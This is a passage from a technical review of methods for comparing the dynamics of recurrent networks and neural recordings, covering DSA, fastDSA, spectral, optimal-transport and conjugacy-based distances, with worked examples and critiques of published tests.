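The solvers differed more in accuracy. The errors of the penalty and Riemannian solvers grew with matrix size, while those of the Landing solver shrank. The penalty and Riemannian solvers also returned distances below 0.001 much less often once the matrices were larger than 2 × 2. The Landing solver got below that threshold far more often and outperformed the original search, so Behrad and colleagues recommend it for most uses.

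This test was easier than a typical comparison of networks in one respect, because all the matrices were symmetric. Symmetric matrices have real eigenvalues and perpendicular eigenvectors, so the DSA distance between two of them is the Euclidean distance between their sorted lists of eigenvalues. Fitted operators for oscillating networks are not symmetric. The test therefore does not show how accurate the solvers are when the angles between eigenvectors matter, as in the shear example.

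Behrad and colleagues also timed the methods on a simulated ring attractor with 100 to 250 neurons. They distorted the geometry of its activity without changing the underlying dynamics. Scores from both DSA and fastDSA stayed nearly constant, and fastDSA ran about 15 times as fast. With a mild distortion, the fastDSA solvers took 117 steps to level off, compared with 84 for the original search, but each fastDSA step was much faster.

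The same paper's discussion gives a speed-up of about 150 for this test. The lower figure is more plausible as a general guide, because a second test, in which the ring gradually became a line, also gave about 15. Some of the gain may come from the automatic choice of rank. The Riemannian solver was faster than DSA on the ring data, but slower on large matrices when both methods used the same size.

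Another way to save time is to compare quantities for which the best C has a closed form. *InputDSA* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) compares matrices that describe how an input spreads through each system over successive steps. C multiplies these matrices on one side only, so ordinary Procrustes analysis finds the best alignment directly. The method requires a recording of the input or a proxy for it.

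## Test cases in which geometry and dynamics disagree

After the sine-wave test, Ostrow and colleagues compared DSA with ordinary Procrustes distance in four tests where geometry and dynamics vary separately.

### Same fixed points, different geometry

The first test builds on a survey of RNNs by Maheswaranathan and colleagues. They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, with 30 random initializations for each of 96 combinations of architecture, activation function, size and regularization. They compared the networks' geometry using a variant of CCA that first drops directions with little variance. On the three-bit flip-flop task, the networks clustered by architecture and activation function.

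To compare dynamics, they reduced each flip-flop network to a graph with one node per fixed point. They started the network 100 times near each fixed point, recorded where it ended up, and used the frequencies to weight the graph's arrows. A stable fixed point has an arrow only to itself, while a saddle point has arrows to the stable points nearby. These graphs varied far less across architectures than the geometry did.

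The survey also describes a case in which geometric scores were misleading because they depended more on the activation function than on whether the network had learned the task. The task was to add up one of two noisy inputs. Trained and untrained networks could correlate more strongly with each other than two trained networks with different activation functions.

Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 flip-flop networks, varying the architecture, activation function, learning rate and random start. They kept only networks with a mean squared error below 0.05 and ran all of them on the same 64 input sequences. Under Procrustes distance, the networks clustered by architecture and activation function, and a linear classifier identified both from the distances with high accuracy. Under DSA, all pairs had distances close to zero, and the classifier performed close to chance.

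DSA gave the right answer here only if the 240 networks share their dynamics. Ostrow and colleagues rely on the earlier survey for this, but the survey supports a narrower claim. Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded networks with an unusual number of fixed points (under 10 percent), and their graphs omit speeds and eigenvalues. On the integration task, for example, all architectures had approximate line attractors, but the gated ones had many more eigenvalues near 1. As in the sine-wave test, a measure that gave every pair a low distance would also have passed.

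In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained a reference network, then trained a second network on the same task. They penalized the second network for activity from which a linear map could predict the reference network's activity. The penalty ignored activity that drives the output, since this has to match if both networks solve the task. On the flip-flop task, the second network had no stable fixed point for any of the eight outputs, and its activity oscillated around unstable fixed points. A third network, penalized for resembling either of the first two, had a fixed point for each of the eight outputs, but none was stable. The second and third networks' outputs were slightly less accurate than the reference network's.

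DSA placed these two networks apart from the normally trained ones, so it does not give a low distance to every pair of networks that solve the task. The eight stable fixed points evidently result from ordinary training, since the task can be solved without them. Linear prediction also separated the networks, as expected, because the penalty targeted it.

On the integration task, DSA partly sorted the normally trained networks by the size of their initial weights, although all of them had line attractors. These differences were much smaller than those between the normally trained and penalized networks, but they show that DSA responds to more than the layout of the attractors.

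### Same average trajectory, different dynamics

The second test uses three models of a choice between two options, taken from *Residual dynamics resolves recurrent contributions to neural computation* (Galgali, Sahani and Mante, 2023). The models have different internal dynamics, but their inputs are tuned so that their average trajectories match.

In the preprint's version of the first model, Ostrow and colleagues use the equations

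dx₁/dt = a x₁³ + b x₁ + u
dx₂/dt = c x₂ + u

with a between −5 and −3, b between 4 and 7, c between −4 and −2, and a small constant input u of 0.1 or −0.1. They also add noise at every step. This model is bistable: x₁ moves away from zero and settles at one of two resting states, which represent the two choices.

The other two models are linear, dx/dt = Ax + û. In one, both rows of A are (0, −1), so every state with x₂ = 0 is a fixed point. These states form a line attractor, which lets the model accumulate evidence. In the other, A = diag(−0.5, −1), and the only fixed point is a point attractor at zero, so the model gradually forgets the evidence.

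Let ȳ be the bistable model's average trajectory for one condition, and x̄ the average of the linear model. At each step of length Δt, Ostrow and colleagues give every trial of the linear model the input

û(t) = −A x̄(t) + (ȳ(t+1) − x̄(t)) / Δt

The first term cancels the average effect of the internal dynamics, and the second moves the average to its target, so the average follows ȳ for any A.

The input does not cancel the effect of A on individual trials. If δ(t) is the difference between one trial and the average, then subtracting the equation for the average from the equation for the trial gives

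δ(t+1) = (I + Δt A) δ(t) + noise

The input cancels because it is the same in every trial, so the internal dynamics alone determine whether a random deviation grows, persists or decays. The table shows how a small deviation in x₁ changes over 20 steps of 0.01 time units, with a = −4 and b = 5.5 in the bistable model and no further noise.

| Model | Deviation after 20 steps |
|---|---|
| Bistable, near x₁ = 0 | about 3 times as large |
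| Bistable, near a resting state | about a tenth as large |
| Line attractor | unchanged |
| Point attractor | about 90 percent as large |

Without noise, every trial would equal the average, so the three recordings would be identical and no method could use them to tell the models apart. DSA can use the noise because its regression includes every individual trial.

Ostrow and colleagues simulated 100 networks of each type, with 200 noisy trajectories per network. Procrustes distance between the averages did not separate the types, while a linear classifier using DSA distances identified them almost perfectly. The published figures are not quite consistent. The paper reports 5,000 comparisons, which would fit about 100 networks in total, but 300 networks give 44,850 pairs. The preprint's supplement lists random parameters only for the bistable model and gives a single matrix for each of the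 others. If the simulations followed the supplement, networks of the same linear type differed little, which made them easier to classify.

The comparison was also uneven, because DSA received single trials and Procrustes received only averages. Geometric measures can also use the noise. *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks* (Duong, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) extended Procrustes distance to compare the size and shape of the noise around each average response. *Disentangling Recurrent Neural Dynamics with Stochastic Representational Geometry* (Lipshutz, Nejatbakhsh and Williams, 2024) applies this measure to noisy dynamics. In two examples, the measure separated internal dynamics from external input, although it does not explicitly account for time.

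Nejatbakhsh, Geadah and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances*, explain when this works. For a linear system with matrix A and noise covariance N, the covariance P of the deviations follows

P(t) = A P(t−1) Aᵀ + N

The covariance P does not depend on the input, so if two systems have the same noise and the same initial covariance, any difference in P must come from their internal dynamics. But if the noise differs, it can hide a difference in dynamics. For example, suppose one system multiplies its deviations by 0.9 at each step and adds noise of variance 0.19, while another multiplies them by 0.5 and adds noise of variance 0.75. If the deviations in both systems start with variance 1, they keep that variance at every step, since 0.81 + 0.19 = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The difference appears only when deviations are compared across time.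 Successive deviations have a correlation of 0.9 in the first system and 0.5 in the second.

Nejatbakhsh and colleagues tuned the noise of the three decision models in this way, and the noise-aware version of Procrustes distance could no longer separate them. DSA could still separate them when its delays and rank were well chosen, and so could a distance that compares the statistics of whole trajectories.

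### Bending a ring and cutting it

The third test changes the geometry of a ring attractor without affecting its dynamics. Ostrow and colleagues simulated rings of 100 to 250 neurons, with a constant input that moved the bump of activity around the ring at a nearly constant speed. After the simulation they transformed each neuron's activation s into

r = 1 / (1 + exp(−βs))

and varied β from 0.1 to 4. A larger β narrows the bump and bends the ring out of its plane. In the preprint, the two leading principal components account for about 99 percent of the variance at small β but only 30 to 40 percent at large β.

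The correct answer is known exactly in this test because the function only relabels the states. It is smooth and strictly increasing, so it does not merge any states, and it is applied after the simulation, so it cannot affect the timing. As β increased, the Procrustes distance from the ring at β = 0.1 grew, while the DSA distance stayed between 0.05 and 0.12. Behrad and colleagues found the same result in the ring test they used to time fastDSA.

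Koopman eigenvalues help explain this result. Any smooth function of the bump's angle θ is a sum of waves in θ, 2θ, 3θ and so on. If θ advances by w per step, these waves oscillate at frequencies w, 2w, 3w and so on. Bending the ring changes the strengths of these waves but not their frequencies.

The fourth test changes the topology. Ostrow and colleagues removed c neighbouring neurons from a ring in which each neuron's connections reach l neurons away, and defined

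α = 1 − c/l

At α = 1 the ring is complete. At α = 0 the gap is as wide as the connections are long, so no connection crosses it, and the attractor is a curved line segment. The networks had 200 to 300 neurons, and the input switched direction at random so that the bump would not get stuck at one end. The DSA distance from the α = 0 network stayed close to zero until α was about 0.9, then jumped almost to π/2. The line segment was also more curved at higher α, and a separate topological analysis showed that the recorded states became more ring-like.

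Strictly speaking, the topology changes only at α = 1, because removing even one neuron breaks the ring. Ostrow and colleagues expected a slightly earlier jump because the data are noisy. When the gap is small, many connections still cross it, so the bump can probably cross it too. DSA may therefore have detected when the network began to behave like a ring.

The size of the jump is harder to explain. If A and B are two r × r operators, the average of ⟨A, CBC⁻¹⟩ over all rotations and reflections C is tr(A) tr(B) / r, where the trace tr is the sum of the eigenvalues. The best C gives an inner product at least this large. Operators for slowly changing activity have many eigenvalues near 1 and hence large positive traces, so the angle between them should be well below π/2. An angle close to π/2 suggests that at least one operator had a trace near zero or that the search for C stopped too early,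 and a change from a line to a ring does not by itself imply either.

### What the four tests establish

In these tests, DSA was insensitive to some differences in geometry and detected some differences in dynamics that Procrustes distance between averages missed. But Ostrow and colleagues chose cases where the two measures would give different results, and each case has a single known answer. Two networks, or a network and a brain area, usually differ in both geometry and dynamics, and nobody knows in advance how large either difference should be.

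Ostrow and colleagues go too far in concluding that DSA captures similarity at the level of topology and quantifies how far two systems are from being conjugate. Invariance to one family of deformations does not imply invariance to all of them. Treated as one-dimensional operators, the rules x → 0.9x and x → 0.5x have a DSA distance of 0.4 even though they are conjugate. The perfect integrator x → x and the leaky integrator x → 0.999x are only 0.001 apart, but they are not conjugate. In both cases the distance reflects the difference in decay rates, not the topology. The bent-ring test could not show this because the deformation left all rates unchanged.

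In one test in the preprint by Ostrow and colleagues, a line attractor follows dx/dt = A tanh(βx) + u. Changing β changes the dynamics, because the rate of return to the line near zero is proportional to β. DSA nevertheless stayed constant as β varied, while the Procrustes distance grew. This agrees with topological conjugacy but is surprising for a measure that normally responds to decay rates. One possible reason is that the inputs of ±1 were as strong as the largest restoring force that tanh allows, so the data may have contained little information about the return to the line.

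Adding unrelated activity to a network is another way to change its geometry. Qian and Pehlevan point out that a network can contain a version of the reference solution in a few dimensions and fill the others with activity irrelevant to the task. This can bring both CKA and RSA between the two networks as close to zero as desired. None of the four DSA tests covers this case. DSA may well be vulnerable too, because it estimates the operator from data that include the irrelevant activity.

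### Measures of intrinsic geometry

Procrustes distance and CKA compare extrinsic geometry, which is how the states are arranged in the surrounding space. Intrinsic geometry is the distances and angles measured along the surface the states lie on. Rolling up a sheet of paper changes its extrinsic geometry but not its intrinsic geometry.

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, compare intrinsic geometry with a method called metric similarity analysis (MSA). Suppose that m numbers, such as two remembered angles, describe the inputs. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the network's state with respect to these numbers, then G = JᵀJ shows how strongly the network stretches each direction of input space. MSA compares the matrices G and G′ of two networks by solving Gv = λG′v and computing

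d = 1 − √(λ_min / λ_max)

The method then averages d over the inputs. For example, if G = diag(4, 1) and G′ is the identity, the first network stretches one direction twice as much as the other, while the second stretches both equally. The values of λ are 4 and 1, so d = 0.5. If m = 1, there is only one λ and d is always 0, so the method needs at least two coordinates.

For dynamical systems, Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino add time as a coordinate, so that G also reflects how fast and in what direction the state moves. They trained RNNs and state-space models (here, linear recurrent blocks joined by a nonlinearity) to remember two angles and reproduce them after a delay. By RSA, a trained RNN was equally similar to trained and untrained state-space models. DSA was more sensitive to architecture, but by this measure untrained RNNs were most similar to trained state-space models. The MSA scores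 reflected both architecture and training.

This comparison also favors the new method, because it assumes that a good measure should group networks by architecture and training. Trained networks of different types may have quite different dynamics, but in the flip-flop test Ostrow and colleagues count insensitivity to architecture as a success. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino present MSA as a complement to measures of conjugacy. MSA requires knowing the function the network computes and having a well-described set of inputs. To use it on brain recordings, researchers would first have to fit a model, usually to densely sampled data, whereas RSA and CKA work with sparse samples.

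*RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (Pellegrino and Chadwick, 2025) makes the theoretical case for intrinsic geometry. Pellegrino and Chadwick prove that if m numbers describe the possible input sequences, the states of a network with a fixed starting state lie on a surface of at most m + 1 dimensions, where the extra dimension is time. The network's weights determine how this surface stretches and bends. In an RNN that must use one input and ignore another, the surface gradually contracted along the direction of the irrelevant input. Pellegrino and Chadwick argue that fixed points don't fully explain such computations, because much of the computation can happen before the state settles, and some networks never settle.

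Their example complicates the lesson of the bent ring, because a smooth, invertible relabelling can undo the contraction as long as it is incomplete. A measure unaffected by all such relabellings would therefore also be unaffected by how well the network suppresses the irrelevant input.

### When geometry is the right thing to compare

Geometry matters whenever another circuit has to read the state. On a flat ring, every weighted sum of the neurons' activities is a single broad wave, a cos(θ − φ) + b, so no sum can be high only when θ is within 20 degrees of north. If the ring is bent so that each neuron responds to a narrow range of angles, a single neuron may be able to signal this. The two rings have the same dynamics, but a weighted sum can pick out a narrower range of angles on the bent one.

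Qian and Pehlevan observed a related difference in trained networks. In the integration task, a linear decoder could identify from a standard network's activity which of the two inputs the network was supposed to add up. For the first of their penalized networks, only a nonlinear decoder reached similar accuracy. If the next brain area or layer can form only weighted sums of this activity, geometry determines what information it can use.

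Distances between states also affect reliability. Halving the distances between the eight memory states of a flip-flop network makes errors more likely if the readout noise stays the same, even if the new dynamics are an exact scaled copy of the old. If the data contain only static responses, such as one activity pattern per image, there are no trajectories from which to estimate a rule. Ostrow and colleagues themselves recommend using DSA together with measures of shape when testing models against brain recordings.

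## Distances based on operator spectra and on noisy trajectories

DSA compares whole operators, so it needs a numerical search for the rotation that best aligns them. Comparing only the operators' eigenvalues avoids this search. Other methods compare the statistics of noisy trajectories without fitting an operator.

### Matching eigenvalues

Let λ₁, …, λ_r be the eigenvalues of one fitted operator A, and λ′₁, …, λ′_r those of another, B. Eigenvalues have no natural order, so the spectral distance pairs them in the way that makes the total difference smallest:

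d(A, B) = min over π of √( Σ |λ_i − λ′_π(i)|² )

Here π ranges over all pairings of A's eigenvalues with B's. Suppose A has the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5, and B has 0.6 and 0.8. Pairing them in this order gives 0.42. Pairing 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.5 with 0.6 gives 0.14, which is the distance because it is the smaller value. Two operators of rank 100 allow about 10¹⁵⁸ pairings, but Glaz notes that standard algorithms find the best one in a number of steps proportional to r³.

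The Wasserstein distance, from optimal transport theory, extends this to spectra of different sizes. It gives each spectrum a total weight of 1, divides the weight equally among the eigenvalues, and measures the least movement needed to turn one set of weights into the other. If both spectra have r eigenvalues, the result is d divided by √r. The distance depends only on the proportion of eigenvalues at each value, so it is 0 between the spectra {0.9, 0.5} and {0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5}, and also between a network and two disconnected copies of it.

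*Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics* (2023) compares training runs of neural networks using the Wasserstein distance between their Koopman eigenvalues. Conjugate systems should have the same eigenvalues, but noise and limited data make an exact match unlikely, so the comparison has to measure how close the eigenvalues are.

Eigenvalues stay the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates, whereas DSA ignores only rotations and reflections. The spectral distance in the earlier shear example is therefore 0 however strong the shear is, so it cannot detect a circuit that works by briefly amplifying its input.

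Spectral distances can also exaggerate a tiny error in the fit. The matrix with rows (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.9) has the eigenvalue 0.9 twice. Replacing its 0 with 0.0001 moves the eigenvalues to 0.91 and 0.89, so the spectral distance between the two matrices is 0.014, while their DSA distance is at most 0.0001. A spectral distance is therefore not simply a more lenient form of DSA.

Some methods add information about directions. *Koopman Learning with Episodic Memory* (2023) searches a system's past for periods that resemble the present, and compares the Koopman modes separately from the eigenvalues. Germain, Flamary and colleagues (2025), in *A Spectral-Grassmann Wasserstein metric for operator representations of dynamical systems*, put both into one transport problem. The cost of matching one eigenvalue λ with another λ′ is

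η |λ − λ′| + (1 − η) d(V, V′)

where V and V′ are the subspaces that belong to the two eigenvalues, d(V, V′) measures how far apart they are, and η is a weight between 0 and 1. Germain and colleagues first convert the eigenvalues to continuous time, so recordings with different sampling rates remain comparable. They prove that the result is a metric, and it outperformed other operator-based distances in their classification tests.

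This metric requires both systems to share a state space. It distinguishes diag(0.9, 0.5) from diag(0.5, 0.9) because a different unit decays slowly in each, while DSA and the spectral distance both give 0. This sensitivity is useful for comparing recordings of the same neurons on two days, but it would be misleading for two separately trained networks, whose units have no natural correspondence.

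### The comparison with kernel DMD

Behrad and colleagues, who developed fastDSA, tested it against a spectral method they call kwDSA. This method fits an operator by kernel DMD and compares eigenvalues by Wasserstein distance. They trace kwDSA to the workshop abstract *Koopman Operator Based Dynamical Similarity Analysis for Data-driven Quantification of Distance*. Two of the fastDSA developers, Ostrow and Fiete, also developed DSA.

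Their first test used two nonlinear systems with the same eigenvalues at the origin but different eigenvectors:

System A: dx/dt = −ax + εxy, dy/dt = −by − εx²
System B: dx/dt = −mx + ky − εx², dy/dt = kx − my − εy²

Here a and b are positive, ε is small, m = (a + b)/2 and k = (b − a)/2. Both linear parts have eigenvalues −a and −b, but the eigenvectors lie along the axes in system A and along the diagonals in system B. Behrad and colleagues ran 80 simulations from 20 starting points near the origin. The fastDSA distances separated the two systems clearly, but the kwDSA distances did not. A classifier also separated them more accurately with fastDSA than with kwDSA across a range of simulation settings.

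The eigenvectors cannot explain this separation, although Behrad and colleagues say they do. The diagonals are perpendicular, just like the axes, so rotating system B by 45 degrees makes the linear parts identical, and fastDSA ignores rotations. If the separation reflects the systems' rules at all, it must come from the nonlinear terms. These terms only rotate the state in system A, because their effects on x² + y² cancel, but in system B they speed up or slow down the decay.

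It is also unclear whether a good measure should separate these systems. Near a stable fixed point in the plane, a smooth change of coordinates can remove the nonlinear terms, so the two systems are smoothly conjugate near the origin, where the simulations began. By that standard, the kwDSA result that they are similar is correct. The systems do differ farther from the origin, where system B has a second fixed point at x = y = −a/ε, although Behrad and colleagues describe the origin as the only fixed point of each system.

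The second test repeated the gradual change from a line attractor to a ring, with white noise added to the recorded activity. The signal-to-noise ratios were 855, 213, 8.3 and 0.6, so at the last level the noise was stronger than the signal. All three fastDSA solvers detected the transition at every level. The kwDSA distance responded less to the transition even with little noise, and it performed worse as the noise increased.

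This is better evidence for fastDSA, since the attractors do differ. But kwDSA differs from fastDSA in both how it estimates the operator and how it compares the results, so its weakness could come from the kernel, the missing eigenvectors or both. Comparing only the eigenvalues of fastDSA's own operators would have isolated the effect of the eigenvectors. Behrad and colleagues include an improved version of kwDSA in their software for cases where comparing spectra is enough.

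### Earlier distances between systems

The idea of comparing systems through the Koopman operator is about two decades older than DSA. Igor Mezić and Andrzej Banaszuk introduced it in *Comparison of systems with complex behavior* (2004). As Glaz explains, their approach needs only one observable y and uses its harmonic averages:

(1/T) Σ e^(−iωt) y(t), summed over a long recording of T steps

With ω = 0, this average is the ordinary mean of y. At any other ω, it detects steady oscillations at that frequency. For the rotation by 36 degrees per step, with y = cos(36°t), the average is 1/2 at ω = 36° and 0 at ω = 108°. For the rotation by 108 degrees, these two values are swapped. Applying periodic functions to y before averaging also captures how often each value occurs. That information alone would not separate the two rotations, because both visit the same ten points equally often. Anything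 that decays averages to zero over a long recording, so the method misses decay rates. *A Data-Driven Koopman-Behavioral Distance for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) continues this line of work.

Control engineers approached the problem through linear models with a state x and an output y:

x(t+1) = A x(t), y(t) = C x(t)

Each starting state produces a sequence of outputs, and together these sequences form a subspace. Changing the coordinates of x does not affect it, so engineers can compare two models by the angles θ₁, …, θ_n between their subspaces. *Exemplar-Free Continual Learning for State Space Models* (2025) gives two such distances:

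Martin distance = √( −log Π cos² θ_i )
Binet–Cauchy distance = √( 1 − Π cos² θ_i )

They nearly agree for small angles. As any angle approaches 90 degrees, the Martin distance grows without limit, while the Binet–Cauchy distance approaches 1.

For two one-variable models with multipliers p and q, whose outputs are p^t and q^t,

cos² θ = (1 − p²)(1 − q²) / (1 − pq)²

The Martin distance between multipliers of 0.9 and 0.5 is therefore about 0.87, and between 0.999 and 0.99 it is about 1.05. The eigenvalue distances are 0.4 and 0.009, so the two measures rank the pairs in opposite orders. The Martin distance responds to the ratio of the memory times. A multiplier of 0.999 halves the state in about 690 steps and one of 0.99 does so in about 69, which matters greatly in a long memory task. But the formula breaks down for a perfect integrator, whose output never decays.

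Binet–Cauchy kernels, which *A Classification Framework for Partially Observed Dynamical Systems* (2016) describes as dot products between trajectories, avoid this problem by giving later steps less weight. If the weight falls by 1 percent per step, the cosine between the outputs of the perfect integrator x → x and the leaky one x → 0.999x is 0.996. Without discounting, the cosine tends to zero as the trajectories get longer. *Metric on Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Perron-Frobenius Operators* (2018) treats x → x and x → (1 − ε)x as different however small ε is, and replaces the discount with a limit over ever longer trajectories. Which choice is better depends on the task, because the discount sets how long the systems must behave alike to count as similar.

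Alignment distances are the closest predecessors of DSA. A linear model's matrices depend on the coordinates of x, so these distances rotate one model's coordinates to bring its matrices close to the other's. *Alignment Distances on Systems of Bags* (Sagel and Kleinsteuber, 2017) extended the approach to kernel-based models of video. Its distance classified moving scenes more accurately than the Martin distance in every setting tested.

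Glaz's pseudometrics of 2024 combine a spectral distance with a comparison of trajectories. A pseudometric is like a metric but may give a distance of 0 to systems that differ. Let Λ_f and Λ_g be diagonal matrices of the two systems' Koopman eigenvalues. Let Φ_f and Φ_g hold the values of the eigenfunctions along the recorded trajectories, with each eigenfunction scaled to a maximum of 1. Glaz considers two errors:

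r₁ = ‖Φ_g − CΦ_f‖
r₂ = ‖Λ_f − C⁻¹Λ_g C‖

C ranges over the unitary matrices, the complex counterpart of rotations and reflections. Ordinary Procrustes analysis minimizes r₁, and matching the eigenvalues minimizes r₂. A single C usually cannot minimize both unless the systems are conjugate, so Glaz uses the two separate solutions to bound the combined error √(r₁² + r₂²). The lower bound combines the smallest r₁ with the smallest r₂.

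Working with eigenfunctions makes the method insensitive to shears without a search over all invertible matrices. But the trajectory term may add less information than it appears to. After t steps along a single trajectory, an exact eigenfunction equals its starting value times λ^t. After scaling, only the eigenvalue and a phase remain, and C can remove the phase, so the smallest r₁ depends only on the eigenvalues, as r₂ does.

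These methods differ in the data they require and in their computational cost:

| Distance | Requirements | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic averages | a long recording of a comparable observable | averages at many frequencies |
| Martin | linear models with matching outputs and decaying activity | direct |
| Binet–Cauchy kernels | matching outputs and a rule for choosing starting states | direct |
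| Alignment distance | linear models with states of equal size | iterative search |
| Glaz | equal numbers of eigenfunctions and time steps | proportional to r³ |
| Germain and colleagues | a shared state space | about n²r² for n recorded pairs |

### Transporting noisy trajectories

Two noisy systems produce different trajectories even if their rules are identical, so it makes sense to compare the distributions of their trajectories. Optimal transport does this by pairing trajectories from one system with trajectories from the other so that the mean squared difference is as small as possible. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues add the condition that how the trajectories are matched up to a given moment must not depend on what happens later.

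The example has one neuron in each system and two time steps. In the first system, the neuron's activity ramps up from a small random number with standard deviation ε at step 1 to σ/ε times that number at step 2. In the second, activity is always 0 at step 1 and is a random number with standard deviation σ at step 2.

Without the time condition, one can pair trajectories that end at the same value. They then differ only at step 1, so the ordinary distance is ε. But choosing this pairing at step 1 requires knowing the second neuron's future. If the pairing cannot use the future, the two final values are independent, and their mean squared difference is 2σ². The causal distance is therefore √(2σ² + ε²). For σ = 1.5 and ε = 0.5, the ordinary distance is 0.5 and the causal distance is 2.18. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues give √(σ² + ε²) instead, because one of their matrix factors does not reproduce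 the covariance it should. With either formula, the causal distance stays large as ε shrinks, while the ordinary distance goes to zero.

For Gaussian processes the distance has an explicit form. Suppose each system has N neurons and T time steps. Let m_x(t) and m_y(t) be the mean activities, and let C_x and C_y be the NT × NT covariance matrices, which cover every pair of neurons at every pair of times. The Cholesky decomposition writes C_x as L_x L_xᵀ, where L_x has only zeros above its diagonal. A random trajectory is then the mean plus L_x w, where w is a list of independent noise values in order of time. The zeros ensure that activity at time t depends only on noise up to time t. With equal weight on means and covariances, the squared distance is

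d² = min over Q, R₁, …, R_T of Σ ‖m_x(t) − Q m_y(t)‖² + ‖L_x − Q̂ L_y R̂‖²

The matrix Q rotates or reflects the second system's neural coordinates, and Q̂ applies the same Q at every time step. R̂ contains a separate rotation of the noise for each time step, R₁, …, R_T. Ordinary optimal transport would replace R̂ with one large rotation that can mix noise from different times.

Gunasingam and Wong proved the corresponding formula for a single variable in *Adapted optimal transport between Gaussian processes in discrete time* (2024). For several neurons, Nejatbakhsh and colleagues knew of no proof that their pairings always include the best one that respects time order. *Adapted Optimal Transport between Filtered Gaussian Processes* (2026) develops the theory further.

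Covariances across time distinguish the earlier pair of noisy systems, which have multipliers 0.9 and 0.5 and a constant variance of 1. If both means are 0, a distance that compares each step separately is 0. Over two steps, L_x has rows (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.44), and L_y has rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87). Without any rotation of the neural coordinates, the causal distance is about 0.59, compared with 0.42 for ordinary optimal transport.

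The causal distance also distinguished the three decision models that Nejatbakhsh and colleagues had designed to have the same means and noise correlations at every step. They matched the correlations by choosing the noise in the two linear models to supply the covariance that the internal dynamics did not carry over from the previous step.

In another simulation, a model of motor cortex built up preparatory activity along one axis, then rotated it onto a second axis that drives movement. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues compared this model with a system that had only the movement signal. As they scaled the preparatory activity down, Procrustes distance and its noise-aware version fell towards zero. The causal distance and DSA levelled off above zero, because even very weak preparatory activity predicts the movement.

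### Demands on trials and alignment

The causal distance requires many trials. With 10 neurons and 50 time steps, the covariance matrix has 125,250 distinct entries, but an estimate from 60 trials has rank at most 59. DSA pools all time steps to estimate one rule, so a single long recording can be enough if it covers the relevant states. However, DSA has to assume that the rule stays the same throughout, which the causal distance does not.

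Unlike DSA, the causal distance also requires both recordings to have the same number of time steps, aligned in time. Both methods search for a rotation, but the causal search alternates between finding Q and finding the noise rotations, and each step is an ordinary Procrustes problem with a closed-form solution. The search may still stop at a local minimum. It doesn't require choosing delays or a rank, as DSA does.

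Nejatbakhsh and colleagues also compared image generation in two versions of Stable Diffusion, a model that turns random noise into a picture matching a text prompt. They used ten prompts, with three sets of 60 trajectories per prompt and model, and reduced the trajectories from 16,384 dimensions to 10. The causal distance grouped trajectories by prompt, while DSA did not. The noise-aware Procrustes distance, which ignores correlations across time, also grouped them by prompt, so the result shows the value of comparing variability but not of respecting time order.

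Unlike DSA, the causal distance depends on the size of a system's deviations as well as the rule they follow. If two systems both multiply deviations by 0.9 but one has deviations twice as large, DSA would give the same rule for both, apart from estimation error. Their causal distance over two steps, however, is 1.41, more than twice the distance of 0.59 between the systems with multipliers 0.9 and 0.5. The causal distance also allows only rotations and reflections of the neural coordinates, so bending a ring attractor would increase it even if the dynamics stayed the same.

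## Searching for the change of coordinates between two systems

DSA and the causal distance align two systems only by rotations and reflections, while a conjugacy may also stretch and bend the state space. Godara and colleagues therefore argue that DSA is not a valid test of conjugacy. Some conjugate systems have operators that no rotation or reflection can align, and some systems whose operators can be aligned this way are not conjugate. Their method and several related ones search for the change of coordinates itself.

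### Two counterexamples

Suppose h maps the first system's trajectories to the second's. Their Koopman matrices, F and G respectively, then satisfy PF = GP, where P expresses the second system's observables, composed with h, in terms of the first system's. DSA allows any orthogonal matrix in place of P. But Godara and colleagues show that, for complete sets of orthonormal observables, P is orthogonal only if h maps the probability distribution of the first system's states to that of the second's.

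For example, let both systems have states spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let h(x) = x². The observable v(y) = √3 y has a mean square of 1, but its translation v(h(x)) = √3 x² has a mean square of 0.6. Rotations and reflections never change the mean square of an observable, so none of them can perform this translation.

Conversely, many orthogonal matrices do not correspond to any relabelling of states. A constant observable stays constant under any relabelling, but an orthogonal matrix can swap it with a non-constant observable such as x.

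Two systems known as Bernoulli shifts show that this freedom can hide a real difference. Each state is a sequence of symbols, infinite in both directions, and the update rule shifts the whole sequence by one place. The first system has two symbols and the second has three, and each position in a sequence is drawn independently, with all symbols equally likely. A state returns to itself after n steps if it repeats a block of n symbols, so the first system has 2ⁿ such states and the second has 3ⁿ. (Godara and colleagues also attach to each state a two-valued label that never changes, which doubles both numbers.) A conjugacy would preserve these numbers, so the systems are not conjugate.

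Their Koopman operators are nevertheless equivalent. Every observable can be built from a constant and basic observables that each depend on the symbols at a few positions, such as 0 and 3. The Koopman operator shifts these positions by one, to 1 and 4, then to 2 and 5, and so on. The basic observables therefore form endless chains in which each one turns into the next. Both systems have infinitely many chains, and the chains of one system can be matched one to one with those of the other. This matching defines a unitary operator, the infinite-dimensional counterpart of a rotation, that turns one Koopman operator into the other.

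The same thing would happen with recorded data, for example if we recorded one symbol per step, coding the two symbols as −1 and 1 and the three symbols as −1, 0 and 1. Each new symbol is independent of the past, so the best linear rule for updating a stack of delays copies the values already in the stack and predicts 0 for the new one. The rule is the same for both systems, so their DSA distance would approach 0 as the recordings get longer, even though the first system produces one bit of new information per step and the second about 1.58.

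### Conjugacy-based similarity analysis

Godara and colleagues propose conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA), which allows only those matrices P that come from a relabelling of states. It has four steps:

1. Fit the operators F and G, using a dictionary of observables Φ for the first system and Ψ for the second. The dictionaries may differ in size.
2. Choose a family of candidate maps h_θ, where θ stands for one or more adjustable numbers.
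3. For a given θ, find the matrix P_θ that best predicts the translated observables, by minimizing the sum of ‖Ψ(h_θ(x_i)) − PΦ(x_i)‖² over many states x_i.
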